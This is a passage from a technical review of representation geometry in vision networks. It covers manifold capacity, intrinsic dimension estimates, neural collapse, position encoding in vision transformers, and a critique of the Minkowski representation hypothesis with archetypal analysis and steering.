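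Suppose a layer has $N$ units and there are $P$ objects. Assign each object at random to one of two groups and ask whether some hyperplane separates the groups, with every image of every object on the correct side. When $P$ and $N$ are large, the answer switches from almost always yes to almost always no as $P/N$ passes a critical value $\alpha_c$, the manifold capacity. Three simple cases show its range:

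- If every object is a single point, $\alpha_c = 2$.
- If every object is $M$ unrelated points, $\alpha_c = 2/M$.
- If every object fills a randomly oriented $D$-dimensional subspace without limit, $\alpha_c = 1/(D + \tfrac12)$.

Real objects fall in between, and their capacity depends mainly on two numbers. Near capacity, the separating hyperplane depends on at most one point from each manifold or its convex hull, called the anchor point. The anchor point changes with the other objects and how they are grouped, so varying these gives a distribution of anchor points. The manifold radius $R_M$ measures how far the anchor points spread relative to the distance between manifold centres, and the manifold dimension $D_M$ measures how many directions they spread in.

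Cohen and colleagues measured dimension and radius in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, using the 10% of images with the highest scores in each ImageNet class. The dimension fell from more than 80 near the input to roughly 20 at the final feature layer, while the radius shrank from over 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8. Capacity, relative to a baseline with shuffled labels, rose about tenfold. An untrained AlexNet showed very little improvement, so most of the change came from training. VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, showed a similar pattern.

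Sparse coding can account for these results. Suppose some atoms are active for every dog, while others vary with pose, colour and background. The shared atoms determine the centre of the manifold, and the varying ones determine its radius and dimension. A network that strengthens the shared atoms and weakens the varying ones will make objects easier to separate. A dimension of 20 would then correspond to roughly 20 varying atoms of similar strength, though it could equally come from a curved surface that bends through 20 directions.

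Capacity cannot distinguish a curved manifold from a flat one with the same convex hull. A set lies entirely on one side of a hyperplane exactly when its convex hull does, so a circle and a filled disc have the same capacity. The same limitation applies to *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026), which describes object classes in well-trained models as linearly separable with high probability, increasingly so in higher dimensions. Capacity theory predicts this for both flat and curved manifolds, because more objects can be separated as the dimension $N$ grows.

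### Intrinsic dimension by layer

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe them with little loss of information. A curved line has an intrinsic dimension of one, however many dimensions it bends through, so comparing the intrinsic dimension with a linear method's estimate of dimension could reveal curvature.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with a method called TwoNN. For each point $i$, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest neighbour. If the points are spread evenly at that small scale over a surface of dimension $d$, the ratio $\mu$ has the distribution

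$$f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \quad \mu \geq 1, \qquad \text{which gives the estimate} \qquad \hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}$$

for $N$ points. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, or 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.035 in 20 dimensions. High-dimensional data therefore has nearest neighbours at almost equal distances.

In most of the 14 convolutional networks tested, the estimated dimension for images of one category rose and then fell from the early layers to the late ones. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, about 20% to 40% of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer, with images from all categories, it ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension in this layer tended to make fewer errors on test images, and the correlation between dimension and error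 was 0.94.

Ansuini and colleagues concluded that activations lie on curved manifolds, based on a gap between two measures of dimension. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN gave about 18 dimensions, while it took about 200 principal components to explain 90% of the variance. For random Gaussian data with the same covariance, TwoNN gave a value two orders of magnitude higher than for the real activations, so the activations are not a flat Gaussian cloud.

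A sparse code could produce the same gap without any curvature. If each activation uses 18 atoms out of thousands, the activations that share a given set of atoms fill only 18 dimensions, but PCA on the whole dataset has to cover the directions of all the atoms. The activations then form flat pieces that meet at corners. The Gaussian data doesn't test this explanation, because it removes sparsity along with curvature. However, with a sparse code, TwoNN would return 18 only if nearest neighbours usually share their atoms, which is doubtful with about 2,000 images from 1,000 categories. Artificial sparse codes with the same covariance and number of points would be a better control.

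The rise in the early layers has a separate problem. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that the true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next. They define it at a point $x$ by how quickly the share of data $m(B(x,r))$ within a distance $r$ shrinks as $r$ goes to zero:

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log m(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

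Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz, meaning they stretch distances by at most some fixed factor $L$. All the data within $r$ of $x$ therefore ends up within $Lr$ of the layer's output for $x$, so the output ball contains at least as large a share of the data as the input ball. The constant $L$ stops mattering as $r$ goes to zero, so such a layer cannot increase the dimension.

The rise that Ansuini and colleagues found therefore can't be a rise in intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer show that in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers, the estimates instead closely follow the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues from layer to layer. This entropy is high when variance is spread over many linear directions. The early rise may then mean that the network spreads images over more directions, as one would expect if it were adding features.

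They conclude that TwoNN's layer-by-layer pattern gives no information about the true dimension. The low values near the output may still be more reliable than the peak, since the estimator works well on artificial data with fewer than about 20 dimensions. The match with entropy concerns the pattern across layers, so it doesn't explain why TwoNN gives 18 dimensions where PCA gives 200.

### Neural collapse

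The activations of some classifiers do come close to an ideal sparse code, but only in the last layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Four things happened together, which they call neural collapse:

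1. The activations of all training images in a class moved towards their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the mean of all classes, became equally long and equally far apart in angle.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lined up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier came to choose the class with the nearest mean.

The angle in the second point follows from simple algebra. If $C$ vectors of length one sum to zero and every pair has the same cosine $\rho$, then

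$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_{i} m_i \Big\rVert^2 = C + C(C-1)\rho, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

For 10 classes the cosine is $-0.11$, and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it is $-0.001$, which is almost perpendicular.

In sparse coding terms, the class means are atoms and each activation uses exactly one of them. The means span $C-1$ dimensions, and their coherence is the lowest possible for $C$ atoms in that many dimensions, the Welch–Rankin bound of $1/(C-1)$. The three atoms at 120 degrees from the earlier example are the case $C = 3$.

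Fel and colleagues cite neural collapse as evidence that features behave as nearly orthogonal directions. This is weak support for sparse coding in general, because neural collapse involves only one more atom than dimensions, and each activation uses a single atom. Superposition requires far more features than dimensions, with several active at once. Neural collapse also applies to networks that learn from class labels. DINOv2 and CLIP are trained without them, so their activations have no given set of classes to collapse to.

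Even in classifiers, collapse is often incomplete. A fully collapsed object would be a point with a radius of zero, but the objects Cohen and colleagues measured in AlexNet had a radius of 0.8. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the activations of test images did not collapse in a ResNet trained on small photographs. In several settings, networks that collapsed more on training images did worse on test images or on new tasks.

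### The tokens of a single image

All of these measurements treat an image as one point, but a vision transformer produces hundreds of tokens for each image. Fel and colleagues examined how these tokens are arranged in DINOv2 by running PCA on the patch tokens of one image at a time. They then coloured each patch by using its first three components as red, green and blue values.

The resulting maps pick out objects. Colours change gradually across an object, and larger changes often occur at its outline. A few components explain most of the variance among the tokens. Fel and colleagues also computed one set of components for five photographs of snow leopards together, and the animals mapped to the same part of the space, so the directions are not specific to each image.

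PCA is linear and cannot create curvature, as Fel and colleagues note in arguing that the smoothness must be real, but a smooth map is not evidence of a curved surface. PCA also favours smooth patterns when neighbouring patches have similar tokens, because directions along which tokens change gradually across the image then carry more variance than directions along which they fluctuate from patch to patch. The first three components will therefore look smooth, and the map leaves out the components that contain the rougher variation. Maps made the same way from raw pixels would show how much of the smoothness was already in the photograph.

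A sparse code would also produce this low dimension if patches share atoms. In a photograph of a rabbit on grass under a blue sky, for example, all the patches within each region might have the same code of eight atoms. The image would then use up to 24 atoms, but its tokens would take only three different values. Three points always lie in a plane, so two principal components would explain all the variance. Patches that contain some rabbit and some grass would fall between the rabbit and grass points and give the map a gradual transition.

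### Whether position causes the smoothness

Neighbouring patches have similar positions as well as similar content, so the position embeddings might be what makes the maps smooth. To test this, Fel and colleagues used the tokens of one million images and trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict where in the image a token came from. The classifier has one weight vector for each of the 256 locations, and these form a matrix $P$. They measured how many directions $P$ uses by its stable rank,

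$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_F^2}{\lVert P \rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ are the singular values. It equals 2 if $P$ uses two directions equally.

The classifier identified each patch's exact location almost perfectly up to layer 8 and much less accurately after that. The stable rank fell throughout the network and approached 2 in the final layers, where the position vectors form a flat sheet. Averaging the tokens at each location instead of using a classifier gave a similar result. The early layers thus have enough directions to distinguish every location, while the last layers have little more than a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The always-on atoms for left, right and bottom are consistent with this.

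Despite the drop in accuracy, deep layers still carry some information about position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports about 20% accuracy in the deepest layers of DINOv2, when guessing would give 0.4%. On a 16 by 16 grid of patches, a little noise in the two coordinates is enough to confuse a patch with its neighbours.

Two results suggest that position is not the main cause of the smooth maps. The position directions matched roughly the third to fifth principal components of an image's tokens, not the first two. When Fel and colleagues removed the position directions from the tokens by projection, the map stayed smooth and still followed the outlines of objects. They show this for one photograph of a rabbit and judge it by eye, so measuring smoothness before and after the removal across many images would help.

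If position isn't the cause, the simplest remaining explanation is that neighbouring patches look alike. Shuffling a photograph's patches before the network processes them would help test this. If the tokens still varied smoothly when put back in their original order, the smoothness would come from the patches' content. If they varied smoothly in the shuffled order instead, it would come from position or from attention between neighbours.

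### Position in other vision transformers

In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) used this kind of shuffling to isolate position. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens, then the rank correlation between that similarity and how close the two patches are on the grid. Because they shuffled the patches but kept the position signals in place, any correlation that remained came from position.

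They compared four transformers that add a position embedding at the input, as DINOv2 does, with four that use rotary embeddings, including DINOv3. In every layer, a rotary embedding rotates the vectors that determine how much two tokens attend to each other, by angles that depend on the tokens' rows and columns. It adds nothing to the tokens themselves. In a supervised transformer that adds the embedding at the input, the correlation reached 93% of its peak by block 2. In the rotary models, it started near zero and took about four blocks to build up.

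When Mannes and colleagues switched off all the rotations, linear probes could no longer recover row or column. With the rotations on, probes at block 4 were 95% to 100% accurate for patches at the edge of the image but only 14% to 56% in the interior. Rotations encode only the offset between two patches, so the network seems to use the border as its reference point. At that depth, DINOv3 therefore encodes position much less evenly across the image than the flat sheet in DINOv2 does.

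They also trained SAEs at block 2 of the models with ordinary embeddings. In the supervised transformer, 20 of the 3,840 atoms carried most of the position signal, and 18 of these each covered a band of one or two rows or columns. Swapping the position atoms' activity between patches lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points across the four models, so the networks rely on position. But an SAE would also divide a continuous coordinate into bands, so the bands need not be separate features of the network.

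The collapse to a plane is not universal either. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* splits each token into the average over all tokens, a position part (the average at that location minus the overall average) and a remainder that depends on the image. In DINOv2, the position part keeps the layout of the grid at every depth. In a supervised transformer of the same size, it shrinks almost to a line by layer 5. By contrast, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reports that a classifier could recover the exact location of output tokens with 100% accuracy in PVTv2, a transformer with overlapping convolutions between its stages.

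### Telling a curved surface from reused directions

A decisive measurement would need to distinguish between three simple shapes that activations could form in a plane. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors in that plane. The activations could form a ring, $r(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v)$, as they might if the network represented the orientation of a line. They could fill a disc if $u$ and $v$ were two features that occur together in varying amounts. They could form a cross if only one of the two features were active at a time.

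| Shape | Principal components | Dimension near a typical point | Local direction as the activation moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring (curved surface) | 2, equal variance | 1 | Turns gradually |
| Disc (two directions together) | 2, equal variance | 2 | Stays in one fixed plane |
| Cross (one direction at a time) | 2, equal variance | 1 | Stays fixed, then jumps by 90 degrees |

PCA gives the same result for all three. Intrinsic dimension separates the disc from the other two, but only the last column separates the ring from the cross. Over a distance $s$ along a ring of radius $r$, the local direction turns by $s/r$ radians. With a small set of reused directions, the local direction stays fixed until an atom switches on or off. On a smooth manifold, the local directions would therefore rotate steadily as the image changes gradually. The test can't rule out a very large set of atoms, because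 many short straight pieces can approximate a curve.

The patches of a single photograph suit this test poorly because there are only 256 of them and they differ in many ways at once. A series of images in which one property changes in small steps would work better. Cohen and colleagues made such series by shifting and shearing photographs, but used them to measure capacity, radius and dimension.

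In *A Patch is More Than a Token*, Wang and Ma (2026) came closer to measuring local directions. They recorded DINOv3's token for each of thousands of patches in 32 different crops of the surrounding image. From 16 of the crops, they built a flat ellipsoid of at most eight dimensions around the patch's usual token, then tested how well it accounted for the other 16. Across four sizes of DINOv3, the ellipsoid explained 70.8% to 79.6% of the variation, compared with 55.0% to 72.3% for the nearest token already observed. The variation had an effective dimension of about 2.5 in the smallest model and 2.0 in the largest.

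The ellipsoid that Wang and Ma call a manifold is flat by definition, so its good fit is not evidence of curvature. Its low dimension may also come partly from the crops, which shifted the patch in eight directions within the two-dimensional image. An ellipsoid built from one patch did not work for another, which is more informative. This is expected under sparse coding if different patches use different atoms, but it is also expected on a curved surface, because the surface's local directions change from place to place. Repeating the measurement on a series of gradually changing patches would show whether the ellipsoids rotate steadily or switch between a few fixed orientations.

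## Sums of convex regions: the Minkowski representation hypothesis

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative to sparse coding, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which each token is a sum of a few weighted averages, each over its own group of archetypes. A token on a rabbit might combine a mixture of animals close to "rabbit", a mixture of colours close to "brown" and a mixture of textures close to "fluffy". These sums form regions with flat pieces that meet at corners, which can look like a curved surface in most measurements. The hypothesis is plausible because attention, one of the main steps in a transformer, adds up weighted averages. But attention is only part of the network, and the three measurements Fel and colleagues offer in support would probably look much the same under sparse coding.

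### The definition

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The convex hull of a few points is a polytope, such as a segment, a triangle or a pyramid, and every point in it is a weighted average of the corners. The Minkowski sum of several sets, written with $\oplus$, is the set of all sums of one point from each.

The hypothesis assumes a large collection of archetypes $r_1, \dots, r_c$ with $c \gg d$, divided into $m$ groups $T_1, \dots, T_m$. Let $P_i$ be the convex hull of the archetypes in group $T_i$. The set $\mathcal{X}$ of a layer's activations satisfies the hypothesis if two conditions hold:

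1. Minkowski sum: $\mathcal{X} = P_1 \oplus P_2 \oplus \dots \oplus P_m$.
2. Block-convex code: every activation $a$ in $\mathcal{X}$ uses only a small set $S$ of the groups, with $|S| \ll m$, and

$$a = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in T_i} w_j\, r_j, \qquad w_j \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} w_j = 1 \ \text{ for each } i \in S.$$

For a small example, take three animal archetypes in the plane, rabbit at $(4, 0)$, fox at $(0, 4)$ and cat at $(0, 0)$, and two position archetypes, left at $(-1, -1)$ and right at $(1, 1)$. The animals form a triangle and the positions a segment. Sliding the triangle along the segment sweeps out their Minkowski sum, a pentagon with corners at $(-1,-1)$, $(3,-1)$, $(5,1)$, $(1,5)$ and $(-1,3)$. A token that is half rabbit, a quarter fox and a quarter cat, halfway between left and right, is

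$$\tfrac12(4,0) + \tfrac14(0,4) + \tfrac14(0,0) + \tfrac12(-1,-1) + \tfrac12(1,1) = (2, 1).$$

Raising the weight of "rabbit" lowers the weight of "fox" or "cat", and the weight of "rabbit" can't exceed one. In a sparse code, each coefficient can change independently and has no upper limit. The code in this example isn't unique, since a token that is a quarter rabbit and three quarters cat, at the far right, also lies at $(2,1)$. It would be unique if the triangle and the segment occupied separate directions, which would take three dimensions.

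Sparse coding with bounded coefficients is a special case of condition 2. If an atom's coefficient runs from 0 to some maximum $M$, the atom's contribution lies on the segment between two archetypes, zero and $M$ times the atom. Evidence that activations are sums of bounded pieces therefore fits both accounts. Evidence for the new hypothesis over sparse coding has to show groups of three or more archetypes that trade off against each other.

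The two conditions are also hard to satisfy together. A Minkowski sum takes a point from *every* group, while condition 2 allows only a few. Suppose each polytope contains zero, so that an unused group can contribute nothing. The outermost point of the full sum in a given direction then needs every group that extends that way, and in some directions that is at least half of them. Fel and colleagues' description in words is looser. They allow different inputs to select different groups, which makes $\mathcal{X}$ a union of many small Minkowski sums,

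$$\mathcal{X} = \bigcup_{S} \bigoplus_{i \in S} P_i .$$

This version is consistent, but unlike a single Minkowski sum it need not be convex.

### Conceptual spaces and prototypes

The idea comes partly from cognitive science. In Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, each domain, such as colour or temperature, is a space with its own dimensions. An object is a point in that space and a concept is a convex region, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) explain in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that convexity would let a learner generalize by interpolating between known examples. Convex regions also arise if people assign each object to the concept with the nearest prototype.

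Fel and colleagues treat their groups of archetypes as Gärdenfors's convex concepts and the archetypes as his prototypes. The match is only approximate, because an archetype is a corner of its region, while a prototype under the nearest-prototype rule lies inside it. Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces is also about human similarity judgments, so although it is a reason to look for convex regions in DINOv2, it doesn't make them more likely unless the network generalizes as people do.

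DINOv2's training gives a more direct reason. Two small networks process the model's output, one for the whole image and one for hidden patches. Each compares its input with its own list of 128,000 prototypes and converts the similarity scores into probabilities. The loss also includes a term that keeps the representations spread out. Fel and colleagues argue that this training favours tokens that are mixtures of prototypes.

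However, the prototypes and the tokens lie in different spaces. Each small network first converts its input nonlinearly into 256 numbers, then compares those with the prototypes. A token can therefore have a probability of 0.7 for one prototype and 0.3 for another without lying between any two fixed points in the 768-dimensional token space.

### The derivation from attention

The main theoretical argument concerns attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's self-attention step. To update a token, head $h$ computes a score $s_{h,j}$ for every token $j$ in the image. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

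$$\alpha_{h,j} = \frac{e^{s_{h,j}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{h,k}}} .$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then uses them to average the value vectors $v_{h,j}$, which it computes from the tokens with a learned matrix:

$$y_h = \sum_j \alpha_{h,j}\, v_{h,j} .$$

So $y_h$ always lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. Next, another matrix $W_h$ maps the result back to the dimensions of the token. Linear maps preserve weighted averages, because $W_h y_h = \sum_j \alpha_{h,j} W_h v_{h,j}$ has the same weights as before. Finally, the layer adds up the heads:

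$$y = \sum_h W_h\, y_h \ \in\ \bigoplus_h \operatorname{conv}\{W_h v_{h,1}, W_h v_{h,2}, \dots\} .$$

The output is therefore a sum of weighted averages, with one group per head and the mapped value vectors as archetypes.

Fel and colleagues also prove that the outputs fill this Minkowski sum if every head can produce every possible set of weights. The heads of the base-size DINOv2 can't, because they compute scores from 64-dimensional vectors, which confines the scores for an image's 261 tokens to a 64-dimensional subspace. The outputs might still fill the sum, but the proof guarantees only that they lie inside it.

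Attention can also concentrate on a few tokens. If one token's score exceeds each of the 260 others by 10, the output lies close to one corner of the polytope, within about 1.2% of the polytope's diameter. If a head attends only to certain subsets of tokens, its outputs lie in a union of smaller polytopes, one for each subset. This could produce the selection of groups that condition 2 requires.

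### Gaps in the derivation

The value vectors depend on the image, while the hypothesis requires archetypes that are fixed for the whole layer. A head that attends to a single token copies that token's value vector, so over many images its outputs could form any shape that the value vectors form, including a ring. The derivation therefore describes where the outputs for one image can lie, but puts almost no limit on the shape of the activations across images.

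One way around this would be to assume the tokens entering a layer are already mixtures of fixed archetypes. If they all use the same groups, their average is another mixture of the same kind. If they use different groups, the weights within each group no longer sum to one, and the average uses more groups than any original token.

Even for a single image, the Minkowski sum isn't sparse if each attention head is a group. Softmax weights always sum to one, so every head contributes to every token, and all 12 groups in a layer of the base-size DINOv2 are always active.

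The derivation also leaves out the residual connection, which adds the attention output to the existing token, and the feedforward network, which is nonlinear and can bend a flat polytope. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that layer normalization isn't linear, because its scale depends on the input, but add that many normalizations become linear after training. This is true of batch normalization, which then uses fixed statistics. But DINOv2 uses layer normalization, which still rescales each token by its own spread. The normalized outputs lie on the surface of an ellipsoid, which contains no straight lines. The activations after a normalization layer therefore can't fill a Minkowski sum of polytopes exactly, though they may approximate one in a small region.

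### Paths between tokens

Fel and colleagues looked for evidence of the hypothesis in tokens from the last layer of the base-size DINOv2, using ImageNet validation images. They first compared two paths between tokens, a straight line and the shortest path through a graph that connects each token to its nearest neighbours. They measured how far each path strayed from the nearest real token. Straight lines moved away from the data quickly, while the graph paths stayed close to it throughout.

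They take this as support for the Minkowski sum, on the grounds that a path along the faces of polytopes is made of straight pieces and looks curved from outside. But a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex. If $x = \sum_i p_i$ and $y = \sum_i q_i$, with $p_i$ and $q_i$ in $P_i$, then

$$t x + (1-t) y = \sum_i \big( t p_i + (1-t) q_i \big),$$

and each term on the right lies in $P_i$ because $P_i$ is convex. Under condition 1, a straight line between two tokens should never leave the set of possible activations, so there is no need to walk along the faces.

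Both the union version and sparse coding can explain the result. In the union version, a line between tokens that use different groups can leave the union. In sparse coding, the midpoint between two tokens with eight active atoms each can have up to 16 active atoms, all at half strength, so it is unlike either token.

A convex set with too few samples would also look similar. In many dimensions, the real tokens closest to the midpoint of a line are often the line's endpoints, half its length away. The graph path stays near the data whatever the set's shape, because it is built from short steps between real tokens.

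A more informative test would sort pairs of tokens by the groups they use. A straight line between two tokens should stay near the data when both use the same groups, and leave it when they don't. It would also help to draw artificial tokens from a known Minkowski sum and a known sparse code, with the same number of points and covariance, and check whether their curves differ.

### Ten archetypes per image

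The next measurement uses archetypal analysis, a method that Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. If the rows of $A$ are the tokens of an image, it solves

$$\min_{B,\,C}\ \lVert A - C B A \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the entries of $B$ and $C$ are non-negative and each of their rows sums to one. The rows of $BA$ are the archetypes, each a weighted average of tokens, and $C$ rebuilds every token as a weighted average of archetypes. This is the hypothesis with a single active group.

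Archetypal analysis had a lower reconstruction error than an SAE with only about ten archetypes per image. Fel and colleagues find this striking because archetypal analysis works under much tighter constraints. They add that a random point in a high-dimensional space almost never falls inside the convex hull of a few others.

The comparison is uneven, though, because archetypal analysis fits new archetypes to each image (7,680 numbers per image), while the SAE uses the same dictionary for all images. The constraints are also easier to meet than they sound, because the tokens of a single image already lie close to a low-dimensional flat space. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components always fits at least as well. The difference between the two errors would show how much the convexity constraint worsens the fit. If the difference is small, the cloud of tokens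 does have a few sharp corners.

Even a small gap would be consistent with sparse coding. In the earlier example of a rabbit on grass under a blue sky, all the tokens were copies or mixtures of three codes, so three archetypes would reconstruct them perfectly.

The result may even count against a sum of several groups. Suppose each token combined three groups of four archetypes, with each group in separate directions. The Minkowski sum would have nine dimensions and $4^3 = 64$ corners, so ten archetypes inside it could not cover it well. If ten archetypes suffice, either one group is enough to describe an image or its tokens fill only a small part of the sum. A direct test would fit one set of groups to many images and compare its error on new images with that of an SAE of equal size and sparsity.

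### Archetypes that are active together

The conference version of the study, by Fel and colleagues, adds a third condition to the definition. Archetypes in the same group should tend to be active together, so that the co-activation matrix has blocks that correspond to the groups. When they clustered the archetypes by co-activation, bright blocks appeared along the diagonal. The co-activation matrix of the 32,000-atom SAE had shown no clear groups.

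Clustering sorts similar rows next to each other, so some blocks will appear in almost any matrix with structure. Clustering a shuffled matrix the same way would show how many to expect by chance. If the matrix pools archetypes from several images, the blocks could simply reflect which image each archetype came from, since archetypes fitted to different images can never be active together.

The blocks also don't show that tokens are sums of points from several convex regions. In archetypal analysis, a token's weights sum to one over *all* archetypes, so a token whose weights within one group sum to one has zero weight on every other group. Blocks then mean that some tokens lie in one small hull and others in another, which would also happen if the tokens formed separate clusters. A token that was the sum of an animal mixture and a colour mixture would need weights that sum to two.

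It isn't clear that a Minkowski sum should produce blocks. If archetypes come in groups of three that are always active, with weights spread evenly over all possible mixtures, the average product of two archetypes' weights is $1/12$ within a group, where the archetypes compete, and $1/9$ between independent groups. Archetypes would therefore co-activate *less* within groups than between them. The predicted blocks appear only if groups are switched off often enough (in this example, at least a quarter of the time). Attention heads never switch off, so the derivation from attention doesn't predict these blocks.

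Fel and colleagues call all three results compatible evidence rather than proof and note that other geometries could look the same. They present the idea as a working hypothesis based on observations of one model, and they don't claim to have identified the groups or linked them to particular heads. For later work, they predict that archetypes should form blocks that match individual heads and that the subspaces of different heads should add up.

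### Convex class regions in other networks

Tětková and colleagues looked for convexity in a different sense. They asked whether the region that a network assigns to a class is convex, and they measured this in two ways:

- For Euclidean convexity, they took pairs of inputs that the model assigned to the same class and placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations. They ran each point through the rest of the network and counted how many stayed in the class.
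- For graph convexity, they connected each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path between two members of a class. The score is the share of points along the path that belong to the same class.

Their networks included two vision transformers trained without labels, data2vec on ImageNet and I-JEPA on images of blood cells. They trained a linear layer on the last hidden layer of each to predict classes. Both kinds of convexity were well above the random-label level throughout the networks, and fine-tuning on the class labels generally raised them.

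In the last layer, Euclidean convexity follows from the linear classifier. The region where a class has the highest score is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex. Convexity in earlier layers is more informative, because the nonlinear layers after them could have made the regions non-convex. It shows that interpolating between two activations with the same predicted class usually preserves that class.

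This result reveals little about the shape of the activations themselves. The interpolated points may get the right label even if they lie far from any real activation, so the result is consistent with straight lines leaving the data. The graph score is also high for curved regions, and *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as an extension of convexity to curved manifolds. Neither score tests for archetypes, and a sparse code with a linear readout would also give convex class regions.

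Tětková and colleagues also report that classes whose regions were more convex before fine-tuning had higher recall afterwards, as Gärdenfors's theory suggests. They call the association strong, but the correlations across all their data, including audio and text, were 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so convexity accounts for only about 5% of the variance in recall.

### Why the groups are hard to recover

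Even if the hypothesis is correct, the activations alone may not reveal the groups. Fel and colleagues give the example of a rectangle, which is the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment. The same rectangle is also the sum of three segments if the horizontal one is split into two shorter ones, and there are infinitely many ways to split it.

A regular hexagon shows a more serious ambiguity. It is the sum of three segments as long as its sides, and also the sum of two equilateral triangles pointing in opposite directions. A researcher who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether the network combines three features with two extremes each or two features with three archetypes each. The three segments could be ordinary sparse coding, while the triangles would be the kind of group the new hypothesis adds.

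The general argument uses the support function of a set, which gives its extent in each direction $u$:

$$h_P(u) = \max_{x \in P} u \cdot x, \qquad h_{P \oplus Q}(u) = h_P(u) + h_Q(u).$$

Splitting a Minkowski sum into its parts therefore means splitting its support function into several, and there are usually many ways to do it. But the choice is more limited than the proof assumes, because the difference between two support functions isn't always a support function. For example, a triangle splits only into smaller triangles of the same shape. If every group were a simplex (a shape like a triangle or a tetrahedron) in its own separate directions, the parts could be shifted, merged or rescaled, but not replaced with different shapes. The kind of ambiguity seen in the hexagon arises when groups share directions, which they must if there are far more archetypes than dimensions.

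The network computes the parts before adding them. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and the outputs of individual heads. In the base-size DINOv2, a token before the final normalization is exactly the sum of its input embedding, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 feedforward networks. Recording these would show what each head added. Researchers would still need to test whether a head's contributions come from a fixed set of archetypes, but they could do this directly, one head at a time.

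### What the hypothesis predicts for steering

Steering means changing an activation on purpose to change what the network does. Under sparse coding, the usual method is to add a multiple of an atom, and nothing in the definition limits how large the multiple can be. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, a concept is a point or a region, so steering should have a natural end. If a token's current mixture in a group is $p$ and the target archetype is $r$, the appropriate change is

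$$a \;\to\; a + t\,(r - p), \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 1 .$$

At $t = 1$, the group consists entirely of the target, and beyond that the activation leaves the polytope. In the earlier example, the token at $(2,1)$ would move to $(4,0)$, becoming all rabbit while staying halfway between left and right. If we instead added multiples of the direction from cat to rabbit, $(4,0)$, the token would leave the pentagon at $(5,1)$, after three quarters of a step.

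Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the benefits of steering with SAE atoms level off or reverse when the added multiple is too large. It could, but such a limit isn't specific to polytopes. If an atom's coefficient never exceeds 10 in the activations a network was trained on, there is no reason to expect the network to respond sensibly when it reaches 100. If the data lay on a curved surface, steering in a straight line would also eventually move activations away from the data.

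Later work on steering has not settled on polytopes either. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) treats each steering method as the shortest path under some measure of distance. Ordinary distance gives straight lines. A measure that counts distances through sparsely populated regions as longer gives paths that follow the activations, whether these form a curve or a chain of flat pieces. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which concerns language models, cites earlier findings that straight-line steering has unintended side effects and makes text less fluent. These problems suggest that straight lines often leave the region where the network works well, which could happen under any of the rival geometries.

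A more specific test would compare adding "rabbit" on its own with adding it while removing the rest of the animal mixture. If the archetypes form a group, the combined change should keep the activation closer to real activations and work better at high strengths. If "rabbit" and "fox" are independent features, removing "fox" should not affect how well the network recognizes the rabbit. The experiment requires knowing which archetypes belong to the group, so it would probably have to start from the outputs of individual heads.

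## What a sparse autoencoder does to curved and nested concepts

An SAE can reconstruct a curved feature almost perfectly and still split it across many atoms. If a network represents the orientation of a line as a point on a circle, an SAE may use dozens of atoms that are each active on a short arc, and no small group of them represents orientation. But an SAE tends to merge nested features such as "dog" and "corgi". Most of what researchers know about these problems comes from theory and artificial data, and the main tests on real activations used language models.

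### The regions each encoder can mark out

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out where in activation space an atom can be active. A ReLU atom is active wherever $w \cdot a + b > 0$, that is, on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU regions have the same shape. A TopK atom is active when its score is among the $k$ largest, so its region also depends on the competing atoms. If the encoder has no offset, doubling the length of an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The TopK atom's region is then a set of pyramids that start at the origin and widen without end.

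Each atom can respond to exactly one concept only if the concepts fit these regions. ReLU and JumpReLU need a flat boundary between each concept and everything else. TopK needs concepts that differ in direction. It also works best if the concepts all have about the same number of dimensions, because it always uses $k$ atoms.

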